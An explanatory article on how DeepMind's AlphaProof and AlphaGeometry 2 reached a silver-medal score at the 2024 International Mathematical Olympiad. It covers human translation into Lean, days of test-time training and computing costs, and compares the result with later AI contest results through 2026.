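# AlphaProof's 2024 Mathematical Olympiad silver: human translation, days of computing and what DeepMind disclosed

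## What did DeepMind announce in July 2024?

On 25 July 2024 Google's AI research laboratory, DeepMind, announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, which was in the silver-medal range for human contestants and one point below gold. DeepMind called this a "silver-medal standard", but the systems did not receive a medal.

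The score comes with two large qualifications. People first translated the problems into formal languages that the systems could process. Three of the four solutions took two to three days each, while contestants had nine hours for all six problems. DeepMind disclosed both facts when it announced the result in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Most of the technical detail came sixteen months later, when Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* in Nature.

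### The contest and its medals

A different country hosts the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each year, and each national team has up to six members. On each of the contest's two days, contestants get four and a half hours to work on three problems, according to the IMO's *What is IMO?* page. Each problem is worth up to seven points, which are awarded for proofs, so a correct number without a supporting argument earns little.

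About half of the contestants win a medal, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so the cutoffs change with each year's results. The 2024 contestants sat their papers on 16 and 17 July in Bath, England, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024). Gold required at least 29 points, silver 22 and bronze 16. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* table lists 609 contestants from 108 countries, with 58 gold medals, 123 silver and 145 bronze.

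The medal cutoffs in the same table vary from year to year, so a medal's colour is only a rough measure of performance. A score of 28 would have earned gold in 2021, when the gold cutoff was 24, but bronze in 2022, when silver began at 29.

### Lean, and what a checked proof guarantees

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Formalization means translating the statement of a problem from ordinary language into a language like Lean. It does not include solving the problem.

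Hubert and colleagues give a tiny example. Take the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean's notation it is:

`∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`

Here `∀` means "for all", `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". A complete proof fits on one line:

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

This small function takes, among other inputs, a proof of P, labelled `hp`, and a proof of Q, labelled `hq`. It returns the same two proofs in the opposite order, which is all a proof of "Q and P" consists of. For harder theorems, people rarely write such functions by hand. They use tactics, short commands that each move the proof forward a step, and Lean assembles the function from them. A core program, the kernel, then checks the finished function.

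If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, provided the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound. DeepMind ran every finished AlphaProof proof through the standard Lean tool again and confirmed that each relied only on Lean's three built-in axioms.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original English problem. If a translator typed `P ∧ Q → P` by mistake, Lean would still accept a proof of it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. In miniF2F, a public collection of formalized competition problems, Hubert and colleagues found some statements that were false and others whose assumptions contradicted each other.

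Joseph Myers, a mathematician and one of the two judges, wrote in a Lean community forum discussion opened by DeepMind's Eric Wieser that formal statements without solutions have "a significant chance of containing mistakes" that formalizing a solution would have revealed (Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*). This is a fairly small worry for the problems AlphaProof solved, because DeepMind published its Lean proofs for anyone to inspect. Myers also wrote his own Lean solutions to the same three problems, without reference to DeepMind's as far as Wieser knew.

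### The two systems

AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. At each point in an unfinished proof, a language model proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, tries those tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches that look promising. The search stops when it finds a complete proof or disproof, or when it reaches its computing limit.

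Four of the 2024 problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "determine all real numbers such that...". DeepMind's translators left the answer blank in the formal statements of those problems. A separate model from Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, proposed candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones and prove the right one. Mathematicians on the Lean forum asked almost at once whether the systems had been given the answers, since that makes many such problems much easier. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that they had not, and that if they had, he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

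AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry, and it doesn't use Lean. At the time, Lean's mathematical library had gaps in olympiad-style geometry (incircles, for example) that made many of the questions impractical even to state. As Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the system has its own compact language. To ask for a proof that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, a translator first types the given facts:

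`triangle a b c; a b = a c`

A question mark comes next, followed by the goal, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. A symbolic engine then applies a fixed set of rules repeatedly until it has derived every fact they yield. Often that isn't enough, because solutions to olympiad geometry problems tend to require drawing something the problem doesn't mention, so a language model supplies the extra points.

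The 2024 geometry problem asks for a proof that two angles in a figure add up to 180°. The first AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind presented in January 2024, could not have attempted it because its language could not express a sum of angles. AlphaGeometry 2, whose language can express such sums, proposed adding a point E on a line already in the figure to form a right angle. That point created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed.

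DeepMind also mentioned a third, experimental system that read the problems in ordinary language, with no formalization. The company said the results "showed great promise" but gave no score. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, enough for gold.

### The score, problem by problem

| Problem | Task | Subject | System | Outcome | Points |
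|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Find all real numbers α such that α, 2α, …, nα, each rounded down, add up to a multiple of n for every n | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved | 7 |
| P2 | Find all pairs of positive integers that meet a condition on greatest common divisors | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved | 7 |
| P3 | Prove that part of an infinite sequence eventually repeats | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Unsolved | 0 |
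| P4 | Prove that two angles add up to 180° | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved | 7 |
| P5 | Find the fewest attempts that guarantee a snail a route past hidden monsters | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Unsolved | 0 |
| P6 | Find the smallest bound that holds for a whole family of functions | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved | 7 |
| Total | | | | Four of six | 28 |

Each day's paper normally runs from easiest to hardest, so a problem's position gives some indication of its difficulty. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* classes AlphaProof's three solutions as one easy, one medium and one hard. It suggests that P1 and P4 might be routine for competent mathematics undergraduates, while a P3 or P6 can trouble professional mathematicians.

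The solution to P6 impressed people most. The problem concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of two equations holds: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or the same equation with x and y swapped. According to the *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), the task is to show that f(r) + f(−r) can take only a limited number of different values for any such function, and to find the smallest limit that always works. Only five of the 609 contestants solved it. The six members of the British team, which came equal sixth of 108 countries, scored a total of 6 out of a possible 42 points on P6.

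The machines' 28 points came from an unusual combination of problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* ranks a British contestant with the same score 59th, directly behind the gold medallists. He solved P1, P2, P4 and P5 but got nothing on P6. AlphaProof solved P6, which almost nobody else could, but failed on P5, which four of the six British students solved completely.

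### Who graded the solutions

Human contestants' scripts at the IMO go through a process called coordination. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), written under an online name by someone who marked scripts in 2024, describes how it works. Before the exam, the organizers fix a marking scheme that lists how many points each kind of progress on a problem earns. Team leaders then review their own students' work and argue for marks, while coordinators hold every country to the same standard.

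DeepMind had two outside mathematicians judge any solutions by the IMO's point-awarding rules, under a protocol it set in advance. Timothy Gowers is a former IMO gold medallist and a winner of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. Myers had won IMO gold twice and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. The Lean kernel first checked AlphaProof's proofs. Gowers and Myers then gave full points to each solved problem, applying the same criteria as for human participants, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024).

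The kernel had already checked much of what a marker of AlphaProof's solutions would normally have to decide. Myers wrote the following year, in a forum thread that Jiang (2025) started, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, that marking formal proofs is easier as long as the only possible scores are 0 and 7 and the formal statements are correct.

The proofs were strange to read. Floris van Doorn, a Lean user who went through the opening lines on the day of the announcement, found that the P2 proof begins with an induction on the number 12, with all the substantive reasoning in the base case and only a trivial step after it. He thought a student who wrote this would probably still get full marks, since IMO graders forgive pointless steps if the right ones are there too. DeepMind's Lean experts later added the explanatory comments in the published versions.

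All-or-nothing scoring raises a question about the point the systems needed for gold. Ralph Furman argued in the 2025 thread that the result was "morally" gold, because any student able to solve P1, P2, P4 and P6 would have picked up at least one mark on the other two. Myers was unconvinced, because the obvious ideas on a hard problem often earn nothing and coordinators are good at turning down dubious claims. The British contestant with 28 points supports Myers's view, having solved four problems completely and scored zero on the other two. But those two were P3 and P6, the hard slots, while the systems missed P3 and P5, and a mark on P5 may have been easier to get. Furman could be right about most students, but the systems did not score that point.

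### When DeepMind had the problems

Hubert and colleagues report that DeepMind halted AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings before the official release of the problems, and that its experts began translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean immediately upon release. Buzzard has also said that DeepMind waited for the public release. If the system had trained on the problems in advance, its result would have shown very little. Google DeepMind's announcement described the problems as "provided by the IMO organizers", which could suggest early access, but this is compatible with the other accounts if the organizers simply supplied the official text upon release. The problems were public by 17 July, when the British Mathematical Olympiad posted them as a news item.

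Myers had written Lean versions of all the shortlisted non-geometry problems before the contest, as part of his work on the selection committee. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that DeepMind saw them, and Hubert and colleagues say that experts translated the problems for AlphaProof after their release.

The freeze applied only to the general system. Once AlphaProof had a translated problem, it kept training on variants of that problem until it found a proof. Its developers call this method test-time reinforcement learning, and it accounts for the days of computing.

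The two systems worked on the same problems outside the contest, under DeepMind's own protocol, although Scientific American wrote that they "entered the competition". IMO rules would have excluded them in any case, because contestants must be under 20 and not yet in post-secondary education. When Buzzard asked on the forum, half joking, whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem, Wieser answered that there were probably other requirements, "such as being human and under 20 years old".

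## What did people do before the systems began?

Before either system started, people translated all six contest problems into formal languages, putting five into Lean and Problem 4 into AlphaGeometry 2's own language. Google DeepMind thanked nine people by name as Lean experts but did not say who translated which problem.

Hubert and colleagues report that the team had already added a few definitions, about 100 elementary theorems and some reusable tactics to the Lean library AlphaProof used, partly to help formalize IMO-style problems.

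### P1, from English to a proof

In English, P1 is to find every real number α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean "rounded down". In Lean, the problem looked essentially like this:

`{α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋} = _`

The part in curly brackets is the set of real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, n divides (`∣`) the sum of ⌊kα⌋ as k runs from 1 to n. The underscore is the blank the translators left for the answer. Van Doorn posted a line like this in the forum discussion that Wieser opened and asked whether AlphaProof had received something similar. Wieser said yes, except that DeepMind had also restricted what could go in the blank. He explained why in a later thread, *The set of all even numbers* (AaronHu, 2024). Without the restriction, a system could fill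 the blank with `Int`, Lean's name for the type of integers. Lean would then read the line as an equation between two types instead of two sets, and nobody can prove or disprove that equation.

Next, Hubert and colleagues generated 500 candidate answers per problem with the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could run Python code and had some hand-written examples to follow. They tuned this step to make the long list likely to include the right answer, even if it also included many wrong ones. One candidate for P1 was `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}`, the set of even integers.

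Filling the blank with a candidate answer turns the line into a statement that is either true or false, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. Bad guesses at P1 can be disproved quickly. "All integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2, and "only zero" fails because α = 2 also works, giving 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n.

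The last step was to prove the surviving candidate. For the even integers, it is easy to show that they work, because if α = 2m, the sum is m·n(n + 1). A human proof that nothing else works can go as follows.

- Subtracting an even integer 2m from α changes the sum by m·n(n + 1), a multiple of n. So it is enough to rule out every α from −1 to 1, leaving out −1 itself and 0.
- α = 1 has already failed at n = 2.
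- If α is between 0 and 1, take the first n for which nα reaches 1. Every earlier term rounds down to 0 and the last one to 1, so the sum is 1. That is not a multiple of n, because n is at least 2.
- If α is between −1 and 0, take the first n for which nα drops below −1. The earlier terms are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n + 1), which again is not a multiple of n.

AlphaProof had to find an argument that does this job, and the Lean statement contains no hint of one.

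Lean users call this "hard mode". In "easy mode", as the mathematician Heather Macbeth put it in Wieser's thread, people provide the answer and the system only has to prove it. Readers had reason to suspect easy mode, because DeepMind's published Lean files show the finished theorem, with the even integers already in the statement. This led AaronHu to ask whether the set had come from the AI or from people, and Wieser replied that it came from the AI. Another source of confusion is DeepMind's own collection of past problems, where the "find" problems do include the answer, according to the notes to *The formal-imo benchmark*. AlphaProof's scores on that benchmark are therefore easy-mode scores, unlike its contest result.

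Mario Carneiro, another Lean user, spotted a loophole and asked what stops a system from answering P1 by copying the set from the question word for word, then proving that the set equals itself. Wieser asked in return what stops a human contestant from doing that. Myers thought this would make P1 awkward to mark automatically, since there are several reasonable ways to write its answer, whereas P2, P5 and P6 each have one obvious simplest form. The loophole made no difference in 2024, because there were two human judges and the answer was as plain as "the even integers".

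### The wrong answers to P6 mostly survived

Hubert and colleagues write in the main text that AlphaProof rapidly refuted the "vast majority" of the incorrect candidates, which isolated the correct ones for full proof attempts. Their methods section gives refutation rates of 99% for P1, 98% for P2 and 7% for P6. If nearly all of the 500 guesses at each problem were wrong, about 5 wrong ones survived for P1, 10 for P2 and 465 for P6. "Vast majority" is therefore accurate for P1 and P2 but badly wrong for P6. The pooled rate for all three is roughly two thirds. The paper gives no rate for P5, although Gemini guessed that answer correctly too.

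The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the mathematics suggests a reason. The answer to P6, the smallest limit on how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take, is 2. Refuting the guess 0 is trivial, because f(x) = x qualifies and yields one value. To refute 1, AlphaProof needs a qualifying function that yields two values, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, which isn't an obvious thing to try. Refuting 3 is harder still, because it requires proving that 2 is always enough, which is most of the problem, so ten minutes was unlikely to be sufficient.

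Neither the paper nor the announcement explains how the system settled on 2. A participant in Wieser's thread passed on an account from Gowers, in which the program generated many answers and eliminated a lot of them with easy counterexamples, but that describes P1 much better than P6. Because the answer is a single whole number, many of the 500 guesses were probably repeats, and the distinct survivors may have been few enough to try them all at length, though this is a guess. The Lean proof that 2 is the smallest value confirms the answer and rules out every other candidate. But nobody outside DeepMind can tell how many wrong candidates also got a long attempt, or whether a person helped to choose.

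### An AI translated the training problems

The announcement describes two translation jobs that are easily confused. People translated the six contest problems, while a specially trained Gemini model translated the roughly one million problems on which AlphaProof practised beforehand. Scientific American described the Gemini translation.

The model produced many versions of each of those million problems, giving around 80 million Lean statements. The developers wanted at least one version of each problem to be faithful, but the unfaithful ones were also useful because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving them. In the contest, a mistranslation would have left the original problem unsolved.

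The machine translator also depended on human work. Experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning step by step for about 50 of them. The developers then expanded the set to about 70,000 examples. They did this mostly by having the model translate problems that already had a trusted Lean version and keeping the translations that a low-powered AlphaProof could prove equivalent to that version.

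### The snail problem

P5 was the problem that gave the human translators trouble. Hubert and colleagues report that the experts' initial attempts to state it in Lean did not succeed within the first day.

The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q5* page gives the problem in simple English. Turbo the snail wants to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns, from the first row to the last. Every row except those two hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo runs into a monster, he goes back to the first row and starts a new attempt, and the monsters stay where they are. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees him a crossing.

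P1 fits on one line because Lean's library already has rounding, sums and divisibility. It has nothing for snails that learn from their mistakes, so the translator has to build that first. In the version by Myers, a strategy is a rule that takes the results of all the attempts so far and returns the next path. Another definition plays the strategy against a hidden arrangement of monsters and records the first monster that each path meets, if any. Turbo wins if some path meets none. Only after all this can Myers write the problem itself:

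`IsLeast {k | ∃ s : Strategy 2022, s.ForcesWinIn k} answer`

In words, the answer is the smallest k for which some strategy is certain to win within k attempts against 2022 monsters.

A small slip anywhere in these definitions produces a different problem. Suppose a translator writes "for every arrangement of monsters there is a winning strategy" instead of "there is a strategy that wins against every arrangement". Turbo may then pick his route knowing where the monsters are. Since 2022 monsters occupy 2022 different columns, one of the 2023 columns is always empty, and he can walk straight down it. The answer drops from 3 to 1, and Lean would accept a proof that it is 1.

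Hubert and colleagues don't say what went wrong on the first day, but Myers's remarks in Wieser's thread make the trouble unsurprising. He called P5 the kind of problem where "it would be easy to make a mistake in the formal statement" unless one formalizes a solution at the same time. He added that there are many ways to state it. He likes to use many separate definitions, while DeepMind's practice was to put everything into the conditions of a single theorem. Myers posted his own statement in September 2024 with a warning that he had not checked it against a solution. He finished a formal solution in November and found no mistakes in the statement. The solution was longer than any other IMO solution in the two public collections he compared it with.

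DeepMind's experts had no time for that kind of check. They eventually produced statements of P3 and P5, according to Wieser, but DeepMind never released them. Errors in those statements wouldn't affect the score, because AlphaProof got no points for either problem. But outsiders can't confirm that AlphaProof was working on the right version of P5 when it failed. Myers considered P3 much easier to state.

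### P4 and the geometry language

P4 needed a different translation. On the English contest paper from the IMO (2024), the problem starts with a triangle ABC and its incircle, the circle that touches all three sides. X is a point on BC such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle, and Y is defined in the same way using AB. After a few more definitions, including I as the centre of the incircle, the task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

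AlphaGeometry 2's language has a short list of relations, including equal lengths, parallel lines, perpendicular lines and points on a common circle. The list in the paper by Chervonyi and colleagues doesn't include "touches". A translator can express it by naming the point where the line meets the circle and stating that the radius to that point is perpendicular to the line and as long as the other radii. This probably explains why DeepMind's diagram of the solution contains four points, D, O, T₁ and T₂, that the problem never mentions and that DeepMind doesn't credit to the system. Unlike E, which AlphaGeometry 2 added, these four seem to be there to help state the problem. They mark the centre of the circle through A, B and C and places where lines touch the incircle.

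To state the goal, the translator needed one of the relations that were new in AlphaGeometry 2. Called `angeq`, it takes a list of lines, a multiplier for each and a constant, and asserts that everything adds up to zero. Each line counts as its direction, meaning its angle to the horizontal. The angle KIL is the direction of IL minus the direction of IK, and YPX is the direction of PX minus that of PY. Chervonyi and colleagues don't print their translation of P4, but its goal has to amount to this, ignoring multiples of 180°:

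d(IL) − d(IK) + d(PX) − d(PY) = 0

### How much help was the translation?

DeepMind asked the judges, Gowers and Myers, about the human translation in advance. According to Hubert and colleagues, the judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements, and less about whether it could translate English under contest conditions. The paper also compares the experts' work to the translations that contestants may receive in their native languages.

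Formalization is only loosely comparable to translation between human languages. Someone translating P5 into French can use the French word for "strategy", but a Lean translator has to decide what a strategy is. Chervonyi and colleagues, also at DeepMind, describe formalization as significantly more complicated than translation between human languages because it often involves recasting the problem in another form. Experts also disagree about the form. Myers (2025) proposed rules for stating IMO problems as a challenge for AI in *Suggested formalization conventions*, partly because there was a lack of published ones, as he explains in the accompanying *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. The choice of form is not always neutral, either. Myers noticed that he stated problems differently when he was also writing the solution, because he would split off conditions into definitions that made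 the proof more convenient.

For the problems that AlphaProof solved, though, the translators had little opportunity to give this kind of help. The Lean version of P1 follows the English almost clause by clause. DeepMind also ran its automatic translator on the contest problems as a side experiment, and it succeeded on P1, P2 and P6, the same three that AlphaProof solved. This is the best evidence that the human translators contributed no mathematics to those 21 points. Proofs that started from the machine's versions would have settled the matter, but the paper doesn't report any. They were probably feasible, since Myers remarked in another context that adapting a formal proof to a differently worded statement shouldn't be hard.

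Reliability is a bigger problem. Shortly before the contest, DeepMind tested auto-formalization on 50 representative IMO problems, and a panel of about three Lean experts judged the results. It got 60% right on the first try: 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. That first try already included a vote among several drafts, as well as quick attempts to prove or disprove the result. For geometry, Chervonyi and colleagues report that Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 past IMO problems that their language can express.

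At those rates, and if the errors are independent, a fully automatic AlphaProof would have had about a 51% chance (0.813 × 0.813 × 0.769) of starting with correct versions of the two algebra problems, P1 and P6, and the number theory problem, P2. It would have had no dependable way to tell if one of them was wrong. The experts removed a substantial risk that AlphaProof would spend days on the wrong problems, though they didn't make the problems easier to solve.

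## How much time and computing did the solutions take, and do later systems need as much?

AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 within 19 seconds of receiving the problem's formal translation. AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each of P1, P2 and P6. Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved one problem "within minutes" and had taken up to three days on the others. Since all three AlphaProof solutions took days, "within minutes" must refer to AlphaGeometry 2's solution of P4. A July 2026 AFP story on GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, wrongly gives two to three days for all four problems.

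Hubert and colleagues report two to three days for test-time reinforcement learning alone, so translating the problems and sifting candidate answers took additional time. Students get four and a half hours to read and solve three problems, so two to three days on a single problem is 11 to 16 times as long as their whole session.

P1 took AlphaProof about as long as P6, although the students found P6 far harder. A problem's difficulty for people was evidently a poor guide to how long AlphaProof would need.

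### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof first searches for a proof using a fixed neural network. If that fails, it changes the network through test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and success here means a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Hubert and colleagues describe the following steps.

1. Gemini receives the Lean statement of the problem, along with examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. It writes related statements, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions or the goal.
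2. Lean rejects any variant that isn't a valid statement. Promising variants, such as those whose text is very similar to the original, become starting points for more variants. After up to 15 rounds of this, there are hundreds of thousands.
3. A copy of AlphaProof's network tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original. Each attempt at a statement begins with a small search budget, which doubles with each recent failure.
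4. The successful proofs and disproofs become training examples, which pair a position in a proof with the tactic that worked there. The system discards failed attempts.
5. The retrained network returns to the original problem and the unsolved variants. The process continues until it proves the original or the computing budget runs out.

In practice, the last three steps run continuously on many chips.

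P1 shows how this could help, using variants invented here for illustration. One variant might add the assumption that α is between 0 and 1 and ask for a proof that the divisibility condition fails. This is one case of the human proof of P1 and is much easier than the full problem. Once the network has found the trick of looking at the first n for which nα reaches 1, it is more likely to try it on the original problem. A false variant, such as "every integer α works", can also help, because the network learns from disproofs too. Nobody has to check in advance which variants are true or relevant.

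Hubert and colleagues compare the method to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to tackle a hard problem by first solving easier, related ones.

### What the computing bought

A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and a TPU-day is the work one chip does in a day. DeepMind spent about 100,000 TPU-days on auto-formalization, the machine translation of practice problems into Lean. The main training on those problems took about 80,000 more, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The total of about 180,000 TPU-days, or nearly 500 years of work for a single chip, excludes AlphaProof's initial training on code and mathematical text, for which Hubert and colleagues give no chip figure.

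Training is done once, and it reduces the computing needed for each later search. By the end of the main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

The cost of attempting a new problem is separate. Hubert and colleagues measured how AlphaProof's results improved with more computing on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry:

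| Average computing per problem | All 258 problems | Algebra (107) | Number theory (74) | Combinatorics (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

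AlphaProof solved a third of the problems with an average of two minutes on one chip, so it doesn't need days for every problem. The bottom row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the top row, but the number of solved problems rises only from about 86 to about 150. The last tenfold increase in computing adds only about 11 problems.

Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements, is by far AlphaProof's weakest subject. Even at 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved only about 16 of the 77 combinatorics problems. Its two failures in the 2024 contest, P3 and P5, were also in combinatorics.

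The table doesn't show how much computing P6 took. Its budgets are averages, the total computing divided by the number of problems. The system stops working on a problem once it has a proof, so the harder problems probably used more than the average. The benchmark scores also come from "easy mode", in which the formal statement includes the answer to be proved, whereas in the contest the system had to find the answers itself. Hubert and colleagues say only that the methods behind the contest version were "similar" to those they measured.

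### Would a larger machine have met the time limit?

DeepMind appears not to have disclosed how many chips worked on the 2024 problems, so we can't convert two to three days into an amount of computing. If one problem needed a hypothetical 500 TPU-days, about 167 chips could finish it in three days. About 2,700 chips could finish it in four and a half hours if the work divided perfectly. That number seems plausible for Google, given the example of 4,000 chips for the main training.

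But some of the training has to happen in sequence, however many chips are available. The network has to find some proofs before it can learn from them, and it may only be able to solve some of the harder variants after learning from easier ones. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how much of the training had to be done in sequence.

Going by the reported times, the systems solved only P4 within the students' time limit. Its seven points are a fair score for the systems as DeepMind ran them, if the limit is applied, and are well short of a bronze medal. DeepMind hasn't reported a run on a larger machine, so we don't know what AlphaProof would have scored on one. The contest problems may even have had to share chips, since the method can train on several problems at once, but Hubert and colleagues don't say whether it did so in July 2024.

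A time limit restricts how much thinking a student can do, but a company can do more computing in the same time by adding chips. A fair limit for machines would have to cap computing as well as time. The IMO has no rule limiting computing because it never needed one.

### Students would also do better with three days

Buzzard and Gowers both objected that students would also score more if they had days to work on the problems. But Gowers also pointed out that earlier automatic provers had been far weaker than AlphaProof, and that the solving times were likely to fall as the methods became more efficient.

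The objection is right about the comparison with students, because scoring 28 after days of work is a different achievement from scoring 28 in nine hours. The medal table can't show where AlphaProof would rank among contestants who had the same amount of time. Gowers's reply instead compares AlphaProof with earlier machines.

The evidence for his first point is strong. Hubert and colleagues list 43.4% as the best result before the 2024 contest on miniF2F, a collection of formalized competition problems. AlphaProof scored 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem. It had the advantage of a corrected version of the collection, but a few repaired statements are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

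His second point was a prediction, and later contests have tested it.

### Gold within the time limit in 2025

In July 2025, Google's Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO by solving the first five problems. Both worked in English, without translation into Lean. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Deep Think also kept to the contest's time limit. IMO judges certified Google's result, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

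The programmer Simon Willison found this much more impressive than the 2024 result because a single model had done it in the allotted time, without anyone translating the problems first. Gowers's prediction about time had come true within a year. It is less clear whether the amount of computing also fell, because neither company appears to have published how many chips its model used.

The 2025 systems were much faster than AlphaProof and scored more points, but they didn't solve any problem as hard as the 2024 P6, which AlphaProof had solved. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* classed the five 2025 problems that the systems solved as easy to medium and the sixth, which neither solved, as "brutal". Epoch AI saw the 2025 results as incremental progress.

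*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests AI models on newly released competitions, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO problems. At that point, only systems that the public couldn't use were able to reach gold within the time limit.

Systems that wrote their proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof had, took longer to overcome its limitations. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic solved five of the 2025 problems and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, solved four. Both companies' models needed rewritten versions of the problems.

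By December 2025, the start-up Axiom had come much closer to exam conditions. It tested its Lean-based system, AxiomProver, on the Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for undergraduates in North America. An official proctor sent the problems after each part of the exam had begun. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems, eight of them before the exam ended. AlphaProof had solved 56.1% of a set of past Putnam problems at an average of 500 TPU-days each. The problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but AxiomProver didn't need days for most of its solutions.

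AxiomProver can also translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Formal proof no longer depends on a team of experts to do the translation, as it did for DeepMind in 2024.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, were the first to announce perfect scores of 42 at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu used a model called dots-note-3.0. GMA News reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

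The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. GMA News doesn't report the limit, so it may have differed from the students' four and a half hours per paper. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned all human intervention during the test and that the IMO organizers graded the solutions. These conditions were stricter than DeepMind's in 2024, when people translated the problems and the company chose its own judges and set no time limit comparable to the students'.

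The perfect scores largely resolve Epoch AI's doubt about 2025, because the systems had to solve the hard problems as well as the easier ones. They don't prove that any 2026 problem was as hard as the P6 that AlphaProof solved in 2024, since only five students solved that problem and at least seven must have solved each of the 2026 problems. But the gold cutoff was 29 in both 2024 and 2026, so there is no obvious sign that the 2026 contest was much easier overall.

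Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four systems besides the official entries also scored a perfect 42 on the 2026 problems. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Das ran the test himself and the IMO didn't grade it, but it suggests that the result didn't depend on one company's special preparation.

The sizes and prices of the newer models are the best evidence that computing needs have fallen as well as times. Xiaohongshu's model is the lightest of the three in its family, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post from a company that makes a coding tool, reports that the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 on the 2026 problems for 12 cents. AI models graded that attempt, and the score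 was only one point above the gold cutoff, so a small marking error could change the medal. But even if the true score was a few points lower, 12 cents would not buy one TPU-day, let alone 500.

These savings apply only to solving problems with a model that has already been trained. The newer systems are mostly general-purpose language models, and no public figure for their training is fairly comparable with AlphaProof's 180,000 TPU-days. Their owners can spread the training cost over the models' other uses, whereas AlphaProof's training served only to prove theorems in Lean.

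By the start of August 2026, AI had moved beyond contest problems into research mathematics. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, described how an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. The main results on these problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

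## Did headlines and critics describe the result fairly?

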